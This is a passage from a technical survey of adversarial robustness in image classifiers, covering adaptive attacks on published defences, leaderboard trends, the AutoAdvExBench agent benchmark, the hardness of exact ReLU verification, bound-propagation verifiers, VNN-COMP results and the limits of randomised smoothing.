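| MeanSparse, on a CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| neural ODE, on a CIFAR-10 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

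In every row, the network with the component appeared more robust than the original under AutoAttack but less robust under a better attack. For MeanSparse, the better attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE, it included adversarial examples made on the original network, so this model shows the second warning sign, a transferred attack succeeding where white-box attacks had failed. Differences of half a point prove little because all these figures are upper bounds, but every apparent gain disappeared under the better attack.

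The accuracy of k-winners-take-all also fell further, from 18.5% to 7.4%, after one more run of Auto-PGD and 30 runs of Square Attack. An adaptive attack on a different network with the same defence reduced that network's accuracy to 0.16%.

### The leaderboard since 2024

The top CIFAR-10 entry, when each model is scored under the best known attack on it, is the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the figure Bunzel lists for the most robust model, but the BPDA attack has since lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

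| Year of publication | Best CIFAR-10 robust accuracy among that year's entries |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The leading networks use adversarial training, but they are much larger than the ones Mądry's group trained and use more data. The top one trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. The list has no entry from after 2024, and Bunzel's July 2026 survey found none either. This could mean that progress has stopped or fewer researchers are submitting models.

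On ImageNet, where robust accuracy averaged 46.7%, the ten most robust models in Bunzel's survey averaged 77.9% accuracy on clean images, 13 points below the best ordinary classifier. The robust models from 2024 had the highest average clean accuracy of any year, 77.35%.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field has moved to language models, where robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate. They call even robustness to norm-limited changes "largely unsolved". They note that an evaluator of an image classifier only has to show that the gradient is smooth and that following it leads to adversarial examples. With language models, the input is discrete text, success often depends on a judgement about harm, and people still find better attacks than automated search does.

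AutoAttack made a decent first test easy to run, and a wrong label is still easy to recognise, so their argument doesn't imply that images have become harder to evaluate. The remaining difficulty is adapting an attack to each new defence, which takes skill.

### Agents that attack published defences

AI agents could take over some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break image defences by themselves. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code that still ran, and ended with 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. The agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images within the usual L-infinity budget. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its accuracy on clean ones.

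The agent worked in four stages: run the defended model, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real implementations in this first test, and its results show where it got stuck.

| Stage | Real implementations completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| run the model correctly | 31 |
| obtain a gradient | 22 |
| make FGSM work | 13 |
| make PGD work | 11 |

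Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. But gradient masking also caused failures. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that only added up the pixel values. When the gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right correction.

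Scores improved within months. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported new results in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published that July.

| Agent | Real implementations broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The exercises use real defence ideas in clean code, so the gap between the columns mostly reflects the difficulty of working with research software. Coding agents have become far more capable since mid-2025, so these scores probably understate what current agents could do.

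Later work automates other parts of an evaluation. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens models for signs of masking, including a gap between white-box and black-box results, before testing their robustness. It applies this process to ten RobustBench models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

The first *AutoAdvExBench* agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a developer could probably afford many attempts to break a defence before publishing it. A failed attempt would still be weak evidence of robustness, because the best single agent in that first test left 40 of the 51 real implementations unbroken, and in 20 of those cases it had not managed to run the model correctly.

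## Proving that a ball contains no adversarial example

Finding one adversarial example proves that a ball is unsafe, but even a long attack can miss one that exists. Proving that a ball is safe requires ruling out every point in it at once, by reasoning about the network's arithmetic instead of testing individual images.

Most of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z). The neuron is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. With the on-off pattern of its neurons fixed, the network is linear, and finding the worst point of a linear function in a cube is easy. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

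### Why exact verification is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network's output fall in a given range. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, in this case by running the network on the image. But no known method finds solutions quickly in every case, and a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all the others.

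The proof turns another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in another list. A clause such as "A or B or not C" needs at least one of its three parts to be true. Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

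y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

Each clause's value is 0 if all three of its parts are false and 1 if at least one is true. The network's output is the sum of these values, so with n clauses it reaches n only if every clause holds. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the output can reach n could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs extra neurons to force each one to be 0 or 1. The condition printed in *Reluplex* also allows an input of 0.5. This can be fixed by requiring max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), which is the distance of x from ½, to equal ½, since only 0 and 1 satisfy that.

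These inputs fill a cube, which is the L-infinity ball of radius ½ around a uniformly grey image. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) uses essentially the same result to show that finding the worst change within a box is NP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is still hard in the worst case for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

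Approximating the answer is also hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating a ReLU network's largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studies the smallest harmful change instead. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always give a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons (ln n is about 9 for 10,000 neurons). The proof covers only changes measured in L1, not L-infinity.

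*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact method is fast on average for every starting network, even after random noise is added to every weight. This suggests that hard cases do not all depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which a little noise would destroy. All these results concern worst-case networks, and trained networks can be much easier to verify.

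### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote ReLU networks in this form so that a commercial solver could search the whole ball. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four constraints and a switch a, which is 0 or 1, describe y = max(0, z) exactly:

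y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Suppose l = −2 and u = 3. With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z.

The L-infinity ball needs only the constraints −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε, which are already linear. The solver can look for a point where a wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one, or find the smallest ε at which such a point exists. It first lets every switch take any value from 0 to 1. This makes the problem easier and allows every solution of the original problem and some others. If the easier problem has no solution, the ball contains no adversarial example. Otherwise, the solver sets a switch to 0 and then to 1, and examines each case.

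Before the main search, Tjeng and colleagues calculated the range of z for each neuron. If the range didn't cross zero, the neuron stayed either on or off throughout the ball and needed no switch. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per image could change state at ε = 0.1. The solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average and settled over 95% of images without having to try both settings of any switch.

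That network was trained with a bound on the loss designed to make proofs easier. A network of the same shape trained against PGD had about 546 neurons that could change state, and the average time rose to 136 seconds. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the solver could only show that this network's error under attack was between 4.21% and 7.21%. Verification time therefore depends heavily on how a network was trained.

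Tjeng and colleagues also found the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for small MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons. Their solver was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The best lower bounds from faster, approximate methods were less than half the true L-infinity distance.

### How often PGD missed an adversarial example

Exact answers let us measure how many adversarial examples an attack misses. For one architecture, trained separately for four budgets, the solver determined whether each image in the MNIST test set had an adversarial example in its ball. The last column below covers only images that had one and that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

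| ε | Clean error | Error found by PGD | True error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. At 0.4, it overestimated it by almost ten.

Tjeng and colleagues then grouped the images by the true distance to their nearest adversarial example. A single run of PGD from a random start was very successful when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. A run succeeds only if the gradient steps from its starting point lead to an adversarial example. In a ball of radius 0.1, adversarial examples may fill much of the ball if the nearest is at 0.02, but if the nearest is at 0.099, they all lie in a thin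 shell at the surface, and probably few starting points lead to them.

More random starts would have caught some of the missed examples. But a developer could exploit this weakness by training a network so that most of its adversarial examples lie just inside ε, which would make it look robust to PGD. Ordinary robust training may have a similar effect by accident, because it pushes adversarial examples outwards but nothing in its objective pushes them beyond ε.

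### Interval bound propagation

Exact solvers are too slow for many networks, so other methods calculate a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for images in the ball. If the correct class scores highest throughout that range, the ball contains no adversarial example. Otherwise, either the ball contains one or the range was too wide to rule one out.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest of these methods, carries lower and upper bounds through the network one layer at a time. Consider an image with two pixels, both 0.5, a budget of ε = 0.1, and a network with two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). The correct class beats the other by a margin of 0.3 − h₁ − h₂, which is 0.3 for the original image.

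| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| each pixel | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₁ − x₂, and likewise x₂ − x₁ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 0.2 |
| margin | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The lowest value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, because x₂ has a negative weight and so takes the upper end of its range. This calculation doesn't rule out a negative margin, so it gives no certificate. The ball is still safe, because only one of the two neurons can be on at a time, which keeps the margin at or above 0.1. The method fails to prove this because it allows h₁ and h₂ to reach 0.2 at the same time.

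For this network, intervals can certify only budgets below 0.075, although the network is robust at any budget below 0.15. In deeper networks, the error can grow with each layer. But the calculation takes very little compute, and a developer can use it during training to get a network whose intervals stay narrow.

### Linear relaxations

A straight line above the ReLU and another below it preserve some of the connection between neurons. For z between l and u, with l negative and u positive, Weng and colleagues used

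u/(u − l)·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l)·(z − l).

In the two-pixel example, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.1. The upper bound on h₁ + h₂ is then

0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2.

The pixels cancel out, and the margin is at least 0.1, which is the exact answer. The bound is rarely exact for larger networks. On small networks, this method certified distances two to three times smaller than the exact ones, but it ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

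The verifier α,β-CROWN uses such lines. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1 and still stay below the ReLU, so the program uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the best final bound. If the bound is still too weak, the program picks a neuron that could be on or off and computes a bound for each case separately. Within each case that neuron is exactly linear, which tightens the bound. This process, called branch-and-bound, continues until the program has proved every case safe, found an adversarial example or run out of time.

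Splitting into cases would have made the interval calculation succeed too. If x₁ is the larger pixel, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 0.2. The other case is symmetric, so the margin is at least 0.1 in both.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition tests verifiers on the same problems and comparable hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The problems also covered aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and other tasks, so the image results are more informative here.

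| Problem set | Network size | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million parameters | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks trained for certification | seven layers | 38 of 60 |

α,β-CROWN had no difficulty with the largest network, but some of that network's problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The choice of problems also affects the other rows. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets left out images that a simple linear relaxation could certify. In the last set, six in ten problems came from images on which α,β-CROWN had previously taken more than 100 seconds or failed to finish within 1,000. These success rates are therefore a poor guide to performance on an average test image.

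Vibecheck came second in the main track, settling 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. A basic program that ran PGD and then tried linear bounds without splitting settled 1,551, so branching and other refinements roughly doubled the number of problems settled.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organisers counted 94 results from the verifier NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They want verifiers to eventually output proofs of safety that another program could check.

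### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. This avoids analysing the network's neurons, but the certificate applies to the new classifier, not to the original network.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel value, and let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above one half, no change with an L2 norm below

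R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 standard deviations, so the certified radius is 0.5.

The formula comes from the worst case, a network with a flat boundary between two labels. If 97.7% of noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 2σ, or two standard deviations of the noise, away from the image. Moving the image to the boundary splits the vote evenly. For any other network with the same p, the vote for the winning label falls no faster as the image moves.

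Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to choose a label and another 10,000 to estimate p, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 get the chosen label, this shows only that p is at least about 0.9993, which limits R to about 0.80 at σ = 0.25.

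This is consistent with the earlier finding that ordinary networks withstand random noise but not attacks. Uniform noise within 8/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.018 per pixel value. With Gaussian noise that weak, a 99% vote certifies an L2 radius of only 0.04. Smoothing needs much stronger noise to certify useful radii, so developers train the network on images with that much noise so that it can still recognise them.

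### Why smoothing gives small L-infinity balls

A certificate for an L2 ball of radius R also covers any L-infinity ball that fits inside it. The corners of an L-infinity ball of radius r are at L2 distance r√d, so the largest that fits has radius R/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.009, or 2.3/255. For a 224 by 224 image, the same L2 radius guarantees 0.33/255, which is less than one step in an 8-bit pixel value.

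On CIFAR-10, an L2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to contain the L∞ ball of radius 8/255. Certifying that radius by randomized smoothing with 10,000 samples requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 0.54, more than half the full pixel range. Few networks could recognise much in an image with that much noise.

Using a different kind of noise usually doesn't avoid this limit, as a simple classifier shows. Suppose the original network looks only at the average brightness of the image, and the noise is independent at each pixel value with standard deviation 0.25. The average of 3,072 noisy values then has a standard deviation of only 0.0045, and is close to Gaussian whatever the shape of the noise. Changing every pixel value by 0.009, the same limit of 2.3/255, moves the average by two standard deviations, which is enough to turn a 97.7% vote into a tie.

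Two theorems from 2020 generalize this. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of noise drawn independently from the same distribution at every pixel, the certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved a bound for any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. If the guarantee has to hold for every possible original network, the average squared noise must grow in proportion to ε²d at 99% of the pixel values. Both results concern certificates based on the votes alone. A method that also used the network's weights could rule out the brightness classifier and might certify a larger ball.

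### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably labels correctly throughout the ball. The network's accuracy under attack can never be lower than its certified accuracy (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026).

Ladner and colleagues include results for CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified the image, found an error or ran out of time. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the share of images it certified and that share plus the share on which it ran out of time.

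| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |

Certified accuracy has risen considerably since Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, whose best CIFAR-10 results were 49.8% at 2/255 and 22.4% at 8/255. At 8/255, however, a certified accuracy of 35.49% is less than half of the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained network keeps under attack. The 35.49% is not the record, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change, as the undisputed state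 of the art at 8/255.

The two figures come from different networks, so the 38-point difference between them does not measure uncertainty about how robust one network is. The certified network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%, so a better verifier could raise its certified accuracy by little more than a point. Its training made the proofs possible but left it less accurate even on clean images, at 57.19% compared with 93.68% for the adversarially trained network.

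The difference also cannot show how far the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy is below 73.71%, because a certificate for one network gives no information about another.

At 2/255, the limits of verification matter more. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, partly because the verifier finished fewer of its proofs. The wide network could still be the more robust of the two, because the possible ranges of their robust accuracy overlap.
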